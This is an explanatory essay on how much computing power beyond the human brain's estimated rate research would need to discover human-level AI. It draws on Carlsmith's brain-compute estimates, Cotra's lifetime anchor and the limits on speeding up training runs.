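# How Much More Computing Power than the Brain's Does It Take to Discover Human-Level AI?

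## The argument and its arithmetic

Forecasters of artificial intelligence have often used the human brain as a benchmark because it is the only working example of a system that can do the whole range of human intellectual work. They ask how fast a computer would have to be to match the brain, and when such computers will arrive. One argument accepts this benchmark but objects to how forecasters use it. A brain needs decades to learn what an adult knows. Researchers who do not yet know how to build an artificial learner will have to try many designs, and they cannot wait decades for the result of each one. The computers used to discover human-level AI must therefore be much faster than a brain, perhaps by several factors of ten, even if a machine no faster than a brain could run the finished product.

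A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP measure an amount of computation, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measure a machine's speed, much like miles and miles per hour. The numbers are large, so they are written as powers of ten. 10^15 is a one followed by fifteen zeros, and an order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

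The brain rate, b, is a computing speed sufficient to do in real time what a human brain does. No one has measured it. The foundation Open Philanthropy judged that 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough, with the right software. That makes 10^15 a reasonable central estimate, though the minimum needed could be lower. Open Philanthropy lists the V100, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000, at up to 10^14 FLOP/s, and Fugaku, a supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, at 4 × 10^17. At those speeds, ten V100s would match one brain, and Fugaku would match four hundred.

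Even a fast computer needs a program. Today's AI programs, called models, contain many adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers by repeatedly running the model on data and correcting it. Running the model after training only uses those numbers. Before training, researchers must choose a design, which here means an architecture (how the model's parts connect), a learning method and a training recipe. A trial means training one design, at any size, to find out how well it works.

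### Dating AI by its hardware

Roboticist Hans Moravec and inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made the classic forecasts of when AI would arrive based on the brain's computing power. They estimated how many calculations per second the brain performs, then extended the trend in computer performance to the point where available machines would match that number. *Brain performance in TEPS*, by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, attributes the same method to Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom.

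The accuracy of the date this method gives depends on its inputs. According to AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, Sandberg and Bostrom expected a $1 million project to be able to buy enough hardware between 2019 and 2044 if one extends the price trend of retail computing, or between 2042 and 2087 if one extends that of supercomputing.

An obvious objection is that fast hardware does not supply the software for human-level AI. Open Philanthropy points out that Moravec and Kurzweil both knew this and had further arguments to answer it. According to the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers, Kurzweil expected brain-like computing power in about 2020 and human-level AI in about 2030. The forecast left about ten years for research because people can develop such software only once they have fast machines. Dettmers thought deep learning (the training of many-layered neural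 networks) supported this. Solid ideas from the 1990s stayed impractical because computers were too slow, and progress came quickly once researchers moved to graphics chips.

Open Philanthropy states the objection more exactly for systems that learn. Developers need enough hardware to train a model as well as to run it, and training means running it many times. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero trained on about 5 million games, which would take a person playing ten games a day nearly 1,400 years. Training turns computation and data into software that nobody knows how to write directly, so a forecaster who estimates the computation needed for training has at least begun to quantify the difficulty of the software.

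Katja Grace (2015), of AI Impacts, showed that estimates based on hardware alone can mislead. Using Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, she found that matching hardware cost about $3 an hour in April 2015 and had become cheaper than a $100-an-hour human in about 2009. She wrote that if Moravec was right and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution would already be under way. It was not, perhaps because Moravec's figure was too low or perhaps because hardware was never the main obstacle, and her calculation does not settle which. Kurzweil's higher estimate of 10^16 calculations per second implied a cost of about $1,000 an hour at roughly the same prices.

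### The question of trial and error

In 2015 a reader on an online forum took the objection one step further. The discussion concerned an essay about the brain as a general learning machine, in which evolution supplies the learning machinery, a rough layout and a few simple circuits, and experience does nearly all the rest. The essay's author thought that something like a thousand graphics chips might equal one brain. The reader asked how large a multiplier to put on top of that for trial-and-error research: ten, or a hundred? With hardware equal to a single brain, it might take a few years of training before a system showed general intelligence, and that seemed too slow for people who work by trying designs to see which one succeeds. (The author's reply came to about a million lifetimes of training.)

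In an older exchange on the same point, also on this forum, one participant said that if the difficulty lies mostly in the software, more hardware would not necessarily help very much. Another replied that of course it helps, because people can search the possibilities faster, and training takes an enormous amount of time.

Another reason to ask the question in 2015 was to guess how much computing power a laboratory would own when it succeeded. If the search takes a machine a hundred times faster than a brain, the same machine could then run a hundred copies of the new system at human speed, or possibly one copy at a hundred times human speed. The multiplier therefore matters for what happens after the discovery as well as for its date.

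### From premises to a formula

The full argument has five premises:

1. A computer at the brain rate can do what a brain does, given the right software.
2. That software comes from learning, and a learner no better than the brain, on a computer no faster than the brain, takes as long as a person does, which is decades.
3. Nobody knows a working design in advance, so researchers must find one by trial.
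4. A trial shows whether a design works only after the learner has gone through most or all of that learning.
5. The researchers have a few years, or a decade, to finish the project.

These premises imply that the project needs a computer many times faster than a brain. The reader in 2015 did not state the assumption that trials must run to full length, but the conclusion depends heavily on it. If researchers can judge a design after one per cent of the learning, the computing needed for trials falls a hundredfold.

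Simple arithmetic gives how many times faster than a brain the computer must be. Let L be the time a person spends learning. In that time a brain performs b × L operations, or about 10^24 FLOP for 30 years at the central estimate. An artificial learner may need more operations than a brain to learn the same things. If it needs e times as many, one full-length training run takes e × b × L operations.

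Trials come in all sizes. Add up the computation of all of them, divide by that of one full-length run, and the result is N, the number of full-run equivalents. (A hundred trials at one hundredth of the full computation count as one.) The whole project then takes N × e × b × L operations. If it must finish within a calendar time T, its computers must average N × e × b × L / T operations per second. Dividing by b gives the compute multiple M, the speed the project needs as a multiple of the brain rate:

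M = e × N × L / T

The brain's computing rate, b, has dropped out of the formula for M. Estimates of b differ by many orders of magnitude, but for a given e this disagreement doesn't affect M. The rate still matters when choosing a machine, because the actual speed needed is M × b. It also matters when someone estimates e from a real training run, because they have to divide by b × L, so an error in b causes an error in e.

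Here are three projects, with e set to 1 and L to 30 years. The speeds and totals use the central estimate of b.

| Full-run equivalents (N) | Time allowed (T) | Compute multiple (M) | Speed needed | Total computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 days | 365 | 3.65 × 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^24 FLOP |
| 10 | 3 years | 100 | 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP |
| 1,000 | 10 years | 3,000 | 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s | 10^27 FLOP |

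Fugaku could just about manage the single run in 30 days. The thousand-run project would keep seven or eight Fugakus busy for a decade.

If "several orders of magnitude" means three or more, only the thousand-run project gets there. For a project of three to ten years, L / T lies between 10 and 3, so the calendar supplies one order of magnitude at most. With e at 1, the rest has to come from N. Over ten years M is simply three times N: 3 for a single run, 30 for ten, 3 million for a million. (A learner a thousand times less efficient than the brain would push M up just as far as a thousand trials. Setting e to 1 isolates the effect of the trials; it is not a finding about machines.)

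Grace estimated in 2015 that computing per dollar took about four years to grow tenfold. At that pace, a project with a fixed budget would be able to afford the hardware about 8 years later if the multiple is 100, 10 years later if it is 365, and 14 years later if it is 3,000. A project with a larger budget could buy the hardware sooner.

### One run soon, or all runs in time

The single run in the table has the smallest total computation of the three cases, but it needs a faster machine than ten runs do because it must finish in a month. Engineers use "latency" for the wait for one result and "throughput" for the amount of work a system finishes per unit of time.

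*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* gives a worked example of the difference between total throughput and the speed of a single answer. A language model that takes about 20 milliseconds per token (a word or a piece of one) can produce only about 50 tokens a second in sequence, because each token depends on all those before it. The hardware can serve many other requests in parallel during those 20 milliseconds, but that doesn't make any single answer arrive sooner.

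The same holds for research projects. Let D be the longest that researchers will wait for one full-length run. The machines that carry out that run must reach e × L / D times the brain rate, however few trials there are. Finishing all N trials within the project's length T requires e × N × L / T times the brain rate. The project needs the larger of the two rates, and they are equal when N = T / D, the number of waits that fit end to end into the project. If D is 30 days, a ten-year project can fit about 120 full-length runs, one after another, on the 365-fold machine that it needs even for a single run. It needs more speed only if it has more trials than that.

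At a multiple of 100, researchers could complete the ten runs in three years either one at a time or all at once. One at a time, each run would use the whole machine for about 110 days. All at once, each would use a tenth of the machine for the full three years. Running them all at once is a poor way to search, because researchers would have to commit to all ten designs before learning anything from the first.

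Mother Jones' *Human Power Computers Are Not Too Far Over the Horizon* (2018) gives a more extreme case. It predicts that software research will take off once tens of thousands of researchers, and not just the one or two hundred with gigantic budgets, have access to computers as powerful as a brain. Ten thousand such machines have a combined multiple of 10,000, which in theory is enough for over 3,000 full-length runs in ten years. But with e at 1, each machine would need at least thirty years to complete a thirty-year education, so the owners would have to pool their machines or learn what they need from much shorter trials.

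If a run can be spread over many machines without waste, which is far from certain, renting them costs the same however quickly the run finishes. Renting 365 brain-equivalents for 30 days takes about 263,000 machine-hours, the same as renting one for 30 years. That costs about $790,000 at Grace's $3 an hour, or $263 million at the $1,000 an hour implied by Kurzweil's estimate. A thousand full-length runs cost a thousand times as much, so the expense depends on N rather than on speed.

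### A strong claim and a weak one

People who say that discovering AI takes far more computing power than a brain has may be making a strong claim or a weak one. The strong claim is that discovery takes thousands of full-length trials, which puts M in the thousands or higher even for a learner as efficient as the brain. The weak claim is that discovery takes only a few full-length trials, but each must run much faster than real time, which puts M in the hundreds.

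The weak claim assumes little more than that researchers don't want to wait decades for a result. Fitting thirty years of learning into a month takes a few hundred times the brain's computing speed, even if the first design works. That is enough to undermine the inference from "computers now match the brain" to "human-level AI is due", but a large company could afford the hardware. At the V100's peak speed and the central estimate of b, a multiple of 365 requires 3,650 chips, which cost about $37 million, and a multiple of 3,000 would cost $300 million. Completing a million full-length runs in ten years would take $300 billion worth of the same chips.

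The strong claim matters most where N is very large, and there it depends on trials being both numerous and long. An opponent can accept that researchers must try an enormous number of designs, but argue that N stays in single figures because they try nearly all of them small and drop the bad ones early. This objection does not affect the weak claim. The weak claim fails if e is well below 1, meaning that an artificial learner needs much less computation than a brain uses while growing up. It also fails if researchers are willing to wait longer for each run, since a team that waits three years needs only ten times the brain rate.

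## The brain's operation rate and the cost of a lifetime of learning

The amount of computation in a lifetime of learning depends on the brain's operation rate. The figure of 10^15 FLOP/s comes from Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and tried four ways of estimating the rate from what neuroscientists know.

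He wanted a rate that would be enough, which may be far higher than the minimum. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge by studying an old bridge over the same river. If the old bridge is brick, a builder can count its bricks and know that this many will be enough, though half as many might also hold. If the old bridge is steel, the builder must first work out how many bricks can replace a given amount of steel. Brains are more like the steel bridge, since nothing in them performs floating-point arithmetic.

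A project trying to discover AI needs to know the operation rate of a system that a feasible training process and engineering effort could produce. Carlsmith mentions this rate but doesn't estimate it. The program that matches human abilities with the fewest operations per second might be so peculiar that nobody would ever find it. Researchers could then need a faster machine than the theoretical minimum even to run their finished system.

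### Counting synapses

Carlsmith puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the computation needed to model the signals that brain cells send one another. The brain has about 10^11 neurons. A neuron signals by firing a brief electrical pulse, or spike, which reaches other neurons through junctions called synapses. Most estimates put the number of synapses between 10^14 and 10^15. The basic calculation is

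synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike

Carlsmith assumes that each synapse receives 0.1 to 1 spike per second on average, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes per second across all the brain's synapses.

The simplest model needs one FLOP for each spike that reaches a synapse. The spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength, and a computer can represent this with a single addition. Carlsmith's high-end figure is 100 FLOP. This covers an estimate by the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, who allots 40 FLOP to modeling how a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and leaves a margin for other complications.

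Multiplying the three low values gives 10^13 FLOP/s, and multiplying the three high values gives 10^17. Values from the middle of each range (3 × 10^14 synapses, 0.3 spikes per second, 10 FLOP per spike) give about 10^15.

Much of the spread among older estimates comes from the firing rates they assume. Nick Bostrom assumed about 100 spikes per second in 1998 and arrived at 10^17 operations per second. But each spike uses energy, and the brain's supply is limited. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. He estimated the average in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, at 0.16 spikes per second per neuron.

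Neurons also have to determine when to fire, and they change as the brain learns. Carlsmith allows each neuron between 100 and a million FLOP/s for firing decisions, or 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for all of them. His upper limit for learning is similar, but his lower limit is somewhat below 10^13 because many of the changes are slow and may need few updates. He doesn't add these estimates together, because the ranges are too rough for a factor of three to matter.

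All of this assumes that a synapse requires no computation except when a spike arrives. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With time steps of one millisecond, that takes 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, which must then be multiplied by the number of FLOP per update. The choice of update method can therefore change the estimate by several orders of magnitude. Neuroscientists also haven't settled how short the time steps must be. Neurons in an owl's hearing system respond to timing differences of less than ten microseconds, though such precision may be rare.

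The method can also produce large overestimates. Carlsmith imagines applying it to a V100 chip that nobody understands. The chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at 10^9 cycles per second, so allowing one FLOP per transistor per cycle gives an estimate of 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip actually delivers about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. Transistors are the wrong level at which to describe the chip's arithmetic, and synapses may likewise be the wrong level at which to describe thought. Recordings suggest that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies mostly along about ten dimensions, so a program might be able to summarise whole groups of cells.

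### Three other ways to get a number

The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do, and scales up to the whole brain. Moravec used the retina, which begins to process what a person sees. About a million nerve fibres leave it. Moravec estimated that each fibre carries the results of ten edge or motion detections per second, and that a robot needs about 100 calculations for each detection. That makes 10^9 calculations per second for the retina. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use, so Moravec's estimate for the retina implies 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the brain.

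But the retina does more than detect edges and motion; for instance, it anticipates moving objects and adjusts to changes in light. Neural networks that predict the firing of real retinal cells need far more computation than Moravec estimated, perhaps 10^13 or 10^14 FLOP/s for an entire retina, and scaling these figures up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. The two retinal estimates differ so much partly because Moravec considered the computation needed to extract useful information from an image, while the later models reproduce the spikes of real cells.

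Carlsmith also bases an estimate on the visual cortex. EfficientNet-B2, an efficient image classifier, uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture, and people recognise roughly ten pictures a second, so matching their pace takes about 10^10 FLOP/s. He then guesses what share of the visual cortex does comparable work and how much bigger the classifier would have to be to see as well as a person. These guesses, which he rightly calls "very made-up", yield a range of 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

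The limit method estimates the most computing the brain's energy supply could support. According to Landauer's principle, a result in physics, erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts could power at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures per second. Ordinary computers erase bits whenever they do arithmetic, so this would cap the FLOP/s of an ideal computer running on the brain's power. It isn't a strict cap on the FLOP/s needed to match the brain, because in principle a system can do a great deal of computing while erasing very little.

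The experts who persuaded Carlsmith that the true figure is lower relied more on how inefficient real biology is. Cells carry chemical energy in molecules of ATP. Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, was very confident that the brain uses at least ten ATP molecules to do as much useful work as a computer does with one FLOP. The brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules per second, so on his view 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s would be more than enough to match the brain.

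The fourth method uses communication within the brain to estimate how much the brain computes. Carlsmith did not vet estimates of this kind.

| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for a whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Spikes through synapses, firing decisions, learning | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional | Moravec's retina | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Functional | Neural-network models of retinal cells | 10^16 to 10^20 |
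| Functional | Image classifiers and the visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Limit | 20 watts and the cost of erasing bits | At most about 7 × 10^21 |
| Communication | Traffic between neurons | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

Carlsmith favoured 10^15 and thought there was a less than 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21. He also warned that the people who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

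The methods are less independent than they look in the table. The visual-cortex range resembles the synapse range largely because of guesses that could easily have been different. The energy argument is a more useful check because it holds under many theories of what neurons compute, but it allows values up to about 70,000 times the top of the mechanistic range.

### Lower and higher estimates

Some AI researchers think 10^15 is too high. One of them treats 10^14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound on what a well-engineered human-level system would need to run. He adapts Carlsmith's calculation, cutting the top of the range for spikes through synapses from 10^15 to 10^14 per second and allowing one FLOP per spike. He suspects even this is too much, because in one plausible model the relevant part of a cortical neuron does little more than combine its inputs with logical ANDs and ORs.

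Engineers who understood how the brain learns could save the most computation by writing the same method directly for silicon instead of simulating neurons. He guesses, admittedly without justification, that this would save a further factor of about 100. A similar saving is possible with old video games, such as those for the Super Nintendo, a 1990 console that ran at about 3 megahertz. An emulator that copied its hardware faithfully struggled to run at full speed on a PC a thousand times faster, but looser emulators had run the same games acceptably on the 25-megahertz PCs of the 1990s. A programmer has to know which details matter to the game before leaving the others out, and nobody yet knows which details of the brain matter.

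A critic of this estimate accepts about 10^14 synaptic operations per second but denies that an ordinary graphics chip rated at 10^14 FLOP/s could perform them. Such chips reach their rated speed only by multiplying large, full grids of numbers, whereas a given neuron connects to only a small fraction of its neighbours. A chip that represents the missing connections as zeros has to process the zeros too. The critic multiplies the number of connections by ten to allow for this, runs all of them 100 times a second whether or not a spike has arrived, and gets 10^17 FLOP/s. He broadly agrees with the defender of the low figure about how much the brain does, but disagrees about how much of a chip's arithmetic would be wasted.

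Some estimates of the brain's computation are higher. Dettmers (2015) put it at about 10^21 FLOP/s, nearly two million times the practical speed he gave for the fastest computer of July 2013. According to Carlsmith, that figure allows for computation in dendrites, the branching fibres that receive a neuron's inputs, and in other parts of the cell. Estimates based on counting synapses treat each neuron as a simple adding device, so the total rises steeply if each neuron behaves more like a network. In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues built a neural network to imitate a detailed model of one cortical neuron, and Carlsmith estimates that it takes about 10^10 FLOP/s to run. For 10^11 neurons, that also comes to 10^21 FLOP/s.

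The matching totals are weaker evidence than they appear. A large network can imitate a small mechanism very inefficiently, as the V100 example shows, and the imitated neuron was itself a computer model. Still, nobody can measure the complete pattern of inputs reaching a neuron in a living brain, so nobody can yet show that a model that needs little computation captures everything that matters.

The most relevant argument for a high estimate of a lifetime's computation concerns learning. Slow processes inside a cell can't affect a decision that the brain makes in a fraction of a second, so they seem safe to ignore when estimating what it takes to run a trained brain, but they could still determine how each synapse changes afterwards. One researcher who considers this important imagines about ten interacting quantities at each synapse, changing 100 times a second. At one FLOP per quantity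 per change, this comes to 1,000 FLOP per second for each synapse, or 10^17 for the whole brain. He says his estimate would be much lower without learning and memory. Carlsmith thinks it more likely that learning takes little computation. If he is wrong, the brain's rate would be higher for training than for running the finished system, and a lifetime would take more computation than a calculation with a single value of b suggests.

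### Memory and communication

When Carlsmith counts operations, he openly makes the simplifying assumption that the numbers to be added are already where the machine needs them. A real machine also has to store and move those numbers. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a whole brain, he had no room for the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic strengths, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every step.

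AI Impacts proposed measuring communication directly, in traversed edges per second (TEPS). The unit comes from a test in which a computer explores a large network by following links from point to point. The test requires little arithmetic and consists mostly of fetching data. If each synapse is a link and each spike crosses it once, the brain's rate is between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. AI Impacts found that the computers it examined had roughly 600 FLOP/s of arithmetic speed for each TEPS. A computer with the same ratio that matched the brain's TEPS would therefore have between about 10^16 and a few times 10^17 FLOP/s.

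Enough ordinary hardware to move the data would also have an arithmetic speed ten or several hundred times the central estimate of b, so the result doesn't show that thinking takes 10^17 FLOP/s.

Storage could have the same effect. Suppose that a model of the brain needs one byte for each of 10^14 synapses, or 100 terabytes. The RTX 4090, a graphics card made for video games, holds 24 gigabytes and performs about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Holding the model would take more than 4,000 cards, which together would run at more than 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, over 300 times the central brain rate. A laboratory that could store one such model would therefore have nearly the 365 times the brain's rate needed to fit thirty years of learning into a month. It might not be able to use all that speed on one learner, because the spare computing power is most useful for running many copies of the same network in parallel.

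The researcher who defends 10^14 FLOP/s expects storage to be a much smaller problem. He guesses that about a tenth of the cortex holds the kind of knowledge found in a large language model of 2022, which takes about a gigabyte when compressed. The whole cortex would then hold about 10 gigabytes, or less than a thousandth of a bit per synapse. A single gaming graphics card could read all of it 100 times a second.

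His low estimate of storage has two problems. First, it assumes that a language model of 2022 already contained everything a person knows about language, which is close to what the estimate is supposed to establish. Second, compact storage can be slow to use. A program may have to work through an entire compressed record to find one fact, whereas a bulkier format lets it go straight there. The brain may use so many synapses because this saves energy and time. The low estimate is possible, but a laboratory would be unwise to base its plans on it.

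### From a rate to a lifetime

Thirty years is 9.5 × 10^8 seconds, which rounds to 10^9. At the central estimate the lifetime total is therefore

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP

Almost all the uncertainty in the total comes from the brain's operation rate. Counting 20 years instead of 30 lowers the total by a third, while Carlsmith's mechanistic range for the rate puts it anywhere from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. A rate of 10^21 FLOP/s would give 10^30 FLOP over a lifetime. The calculation starts at birth, so it leaves out whatever evolution did to produce a brain that can learn.

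Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, used the same calculation in a 2020 draft report on AI timelines. She called it the lifetime anchor. It was one of several reference points for guessing how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She estimated that 10^24 FLOP would have cost about $10 million in 2019.

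She found this suspiciously cheap, because if a lifetime's worth of operations were enough, developers could have afforded to build transformative AI years earlier. The anchor also fitted poorly with what was then known about how much data large neural networks need. She gave it only 5% of the weight in her overall forecast.

The price is weak evidence against the lifetime total, though, because it only shows that money was not the obstacle. If the brain learns by a method that nobody has discovered, a laboratory could have had a hundred times the necessary computing and still have failed. Researchers would then have to search for a design. Nobody had yet succeeded with the lifetime total, but that is no reason to dismiss it when estimating how much computing discovery takes.

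### Cotra's factor of 1,000

In the lifetime anchor, Cotra allowed for a machine learning less efficiently than a child. She multiplied the total computation by an uncertain factor centred on 1,000, which is the e in the formula M = e × N × L / T. This brings the median estimate to 10^27 FLOP, which would cost $10 billion at her 2019 price.

One of her reasons was that neural networks typically need much more data than people do to learn a task. Another came from comparing how much energy human inventions and their counterparts in nature take to operate and to manufacture. The natural counterparts were more efficient by roughly one to three orders of magnitude in one comparison and three to five in the other, and those ranges meet at a factor of 1,000.

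The researcher who later defended 10^14 FLOP/s objected that the second reason counts the same inefficiency twice. Carlsmith had converted the work of neurons into the arithmetic a computer would need to do it, so Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s already includes whatever efficiency silicon loses by imitating biology.

A computer that performs 5 × 10^9 FLOP per joule needs 200 kilowatts to run at 10^15 FLOP/s, ten thousand times what a brain uses. That figure comes from the performance of an actual human invention, so it already includes any inefficiency relative to living things. Raising it to 200 megawatts on the grounds that human inventions are generally a thousand times less efficient than living things would count the inefficiency twice.

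He went further and argued that e should eventually fall well below 1. A program that simulated every relevant neuron would have an e of 1 by definition, but that is a poor way to write software. For example, some animals have small rings of neurons that produce a steady rhythm for movements such as walking. A program could produce a similar rhythm by computing a sine wave, which takes far less arithmetic than simulating 30 neurons and all their connections. Silicon circuits also switch about ten million times faster than neurons, so programs can use methods with too many sequential steps for any brain.

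The double-counting objection works against the comparison with manufactured objects, but it doesn't answer the point about data. Carlsmith's conversion covers the computation needed to do what a brain does in a second, not how many seconds of experience a machine needs. If an artificial learner needs to see everything a thousand times, e is 1,000 however carefully anyone estimated b. The critic replies that a machine using the brain's own learning method should learn from as little experience as a brain. That is fair, but researchers would get that low value of e by succeeding in the search. While they were still trying out inferior designs, they would face the higher value.

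The case for a low total can also count a saving twice. The expected gain from writing an algorithm directly instead of simulating neurons can be included by reducing b from 10^16 to 10^14 or by reducing e from 1 to 0.01, but doing both counts the same factor of 100 twice. The computation needed for an education depends only on the product e × b, so each saving should be included in just one of the two factors.

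### How much experience a machine needs

Language gives the clearest comparison of human and machine learning because words are easy to count. A child who heard 150 words a minute for 16 hours a day would hear about a billion words in 20 years. Real children hear far fewer, so a billion is a generous upper limit even for a keen reader.

OpenAI trained its 2020 language model, GPT-3, on about 300 billion tokens, and Alibaba reported training its 2025 Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion. A token is usually a bit shorter than a word, so Qwen3's training text was more than 20,000 times as long as everything the child could have heard. If a child actually hears a tenth of that maximum, the ratio is over 200,000.

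It would be a mistake to use these ratios as values of e, which measures computation. At the central estimate a brain performs 10^24 operations while hearing at most a billion words, or at least 10^15 for each word. GPT-3's training used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 10^12 per token. It needed hundreds of times more language than a person and got through it with about a third of the arithmetic. (Most of the brain's work has nothing to do with words, of course. If language takes up about a hundredth of the brain's activity, its share of a lifetime is 10^22 FLOP, and GPT-3 used thirty times as much.)

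The brain may use more computation per example so that it can learn from fewer examples. In neural networks, a larger model generally learns more from each example but also does more arithmetic on each one. An engineer with plenty of text and limited computing power will choose a smaller model and train it on more text. Evolution couldn't make up for a smaller brain in this way, because children can't collect a trillion words and nobody lives long enough to study for a million years. Under those conditions, one might expect a very large network that learns a lot from little experience. This explanation requires the brain to be large in the relevant sense, and the estimate of 10 gigabytes would count against it.

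In vision the difference looks smaller. Carlsmith cites an image classifier, ResNet-152, that uses about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, enough to label a billion pictures. At ten pictures a second, a person would take in a billion pictures in about three years. A three-year-old has had comparable practice, though no one labelled the pictures for her, and she has also learned to do many other things with what she sees.

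None of these comparisons gives a value for e, because in each case the machine and the person learned different things. GPT-3 had learned more facts than any adult but couldn't do most adults' jobs. Qwen3's training covered more than a hundred languages. To measure e properly, researchers would need a machine that had learned everything an adult has, and they would have one only after the search for a design had succeeded. Until then, the comparisons are only a rough guide. They show an enormous gap in data and a gap in computation that could be much smaller.

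### The range for one full education

The table gives e × b × L, the computation needed for one full-length training run, for three values of each uncertain factor. L is 10^9 seconds throughout.

| Brain rate (b) | e = 0.01 | e = 1 | e = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 FLOP/s | 10^21 | 10^23 | 10^26 |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^22 | 10^24 | 10^27 |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^24 | 10^26 | 10^29 |

The lowest figure, 10^21, is the least reliable because it probably counts the saving from efficient programming twice, once in each factor. The highest is possible, but it combines two pessimistic guesses: that the brain does a great deal of computation and that machines need a thousand times more. A range of 10^22 to 10^27 covers most of the positions described here. Within it, 10^24 is a convenient reference point, but there is no strong reason to think the true value is close to it.

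The disagreement over e affects the compute multiple more than the disagreement over b, because b cancels out. Finishing one full-length run in three years requires ten times the brain's rate if e is 1, 10,000 times if e is 1,000, and a tenth if e is 0.01. If e is 1,000, testing a single design therefore already requires the "several orders of magnitude."

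## How far a single training run can be speeded up

The formula for M counts operations but doesn't account for their order, and some operations can't start until others have finished. A computer with 365 times the brain's speed might therefore fit thirty years of learning into a month, or it might be idle most of the time.

A neural network's training can be speeded up in two ways. Serial speed-up runs one learner faster, so it goes through the same experiences in the same order in less time. Parallel speed-up runs many copies of the learner at normal speed, each on different material, and keeps combining what they learn into one shared network. With 365 copies, the network gets a year of experience every day.

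### Why copies are cheaper than speed

The author of the 2015 essay on the brain as a learning machine gave a rough relation for what a graphics chip can do:

FLOP/s × software efficiency = copies × update frequency × synapses

A synapse here is one connection in an artificial network, and the update frequency is how many times per second the program recalculates the whole network. Software efficiency falls below 1 when the chip is idle part of the time.

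A high-end chip of 2015 performed about 10^12 FLOP/s. By the author's figures, it could run 100 copies of a network with a billion synapses, each updating ten times a second. That is 10^12 synapse updates a second, so the efficiency is 1. If the chip ran a single copy just as efficiently, that copy would update 1,000 times a second. He expected only about 50, an efficiency of 0.05.

The chip loses so much speed because it has to fetch the strength of each connection from memory before using it, and fetching takes much longer than multiplying. When it runs 100 copies of the same network, it fetches each strength once and uses it 100 times. Newer chips have the same problem. According to *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024), Nvidia's H100 can do about 300 multiplications and additions in the time it takes to move one byte.

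In a later exchange, the essay's author applied this to a network the size of a brain. He estimated that storing one would take about a thousand graphics chips, which could do enough arithmetic to run about a thousand copies of it. A laboratory with a million chips would get a thousand different minds, with a thousand copies of each, rather than one mind at a thousand times human speed.

He concluded that a thousandfold parallel speed-up is feasible on graphics chips and a thousandfold serial one is not. For training he thought this hardly mattered, because the copies pool what they learn, and a thousand of them could get through a human lifetime in about a month. (Thirty years divided by a thousand is eleven days, so his estimate leaves room for some waste.)

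Memory alone doesn't rule out serial speed-up. If engineers spread one network over a million chips instead of a thousand, each chip has a thousandth as much to read and can read it a thousand times as often. But the chips must then exchange results constantly, and each exchange takes time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for one matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a neural network, on Nvidia's A100 chip. They allow 9 microseconds with network delay included.

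In a typical large network of 100 blocks, one learning step takes 400 of these multiplications in sequence, 200 to calculate an answer and 200 to work backwards from the error. Each step therefore takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, however many chips are used. A learner that can't pool experience at all would have to take its learning steps one by one. Its thirty years would take longer the more often it had to learn something before going on to the next experience.

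| Learning steps per second of experience | Steps in 30 years | Shortest training time | Greatest serial speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^9 | 42 days | 280 |
| 10 | 10^10 | 14 months | 28 |
| 100 | 10^11 | 11 years | 2.8 |

A thousandfold serial speed-up is impossible in all three cases, which supports the essay author's claim for a network this deep. A shallower network would be faster, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think engineers might cut the delays tenfold at most. But if one learning step per second is enough, as in the first row, even a strictly serial learner could complete the equivalent of a human upbringing in six weeks.

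### Batches and steps

Parallel speed-up has a limit too, because of how neural networks learn. A training program measures how wrong the network's outputs are (the loss) and calculates the gradient, the direction in which to change the network's numbers to reduce the loss fastest. It takes a small step in that direction, then repeats.

A gradient calculated from a single example is unreliable because the example may be unusual, so programs average the gradients from a batch of examples, which many chips can process at the same time. The average from a larger batch gives a more accurate direction, so the program can take larger steps and needs fewer of them. Beyond some batch size, the average is so accurate that more examples barely change it, and using more chips to process them barely speeds up training.

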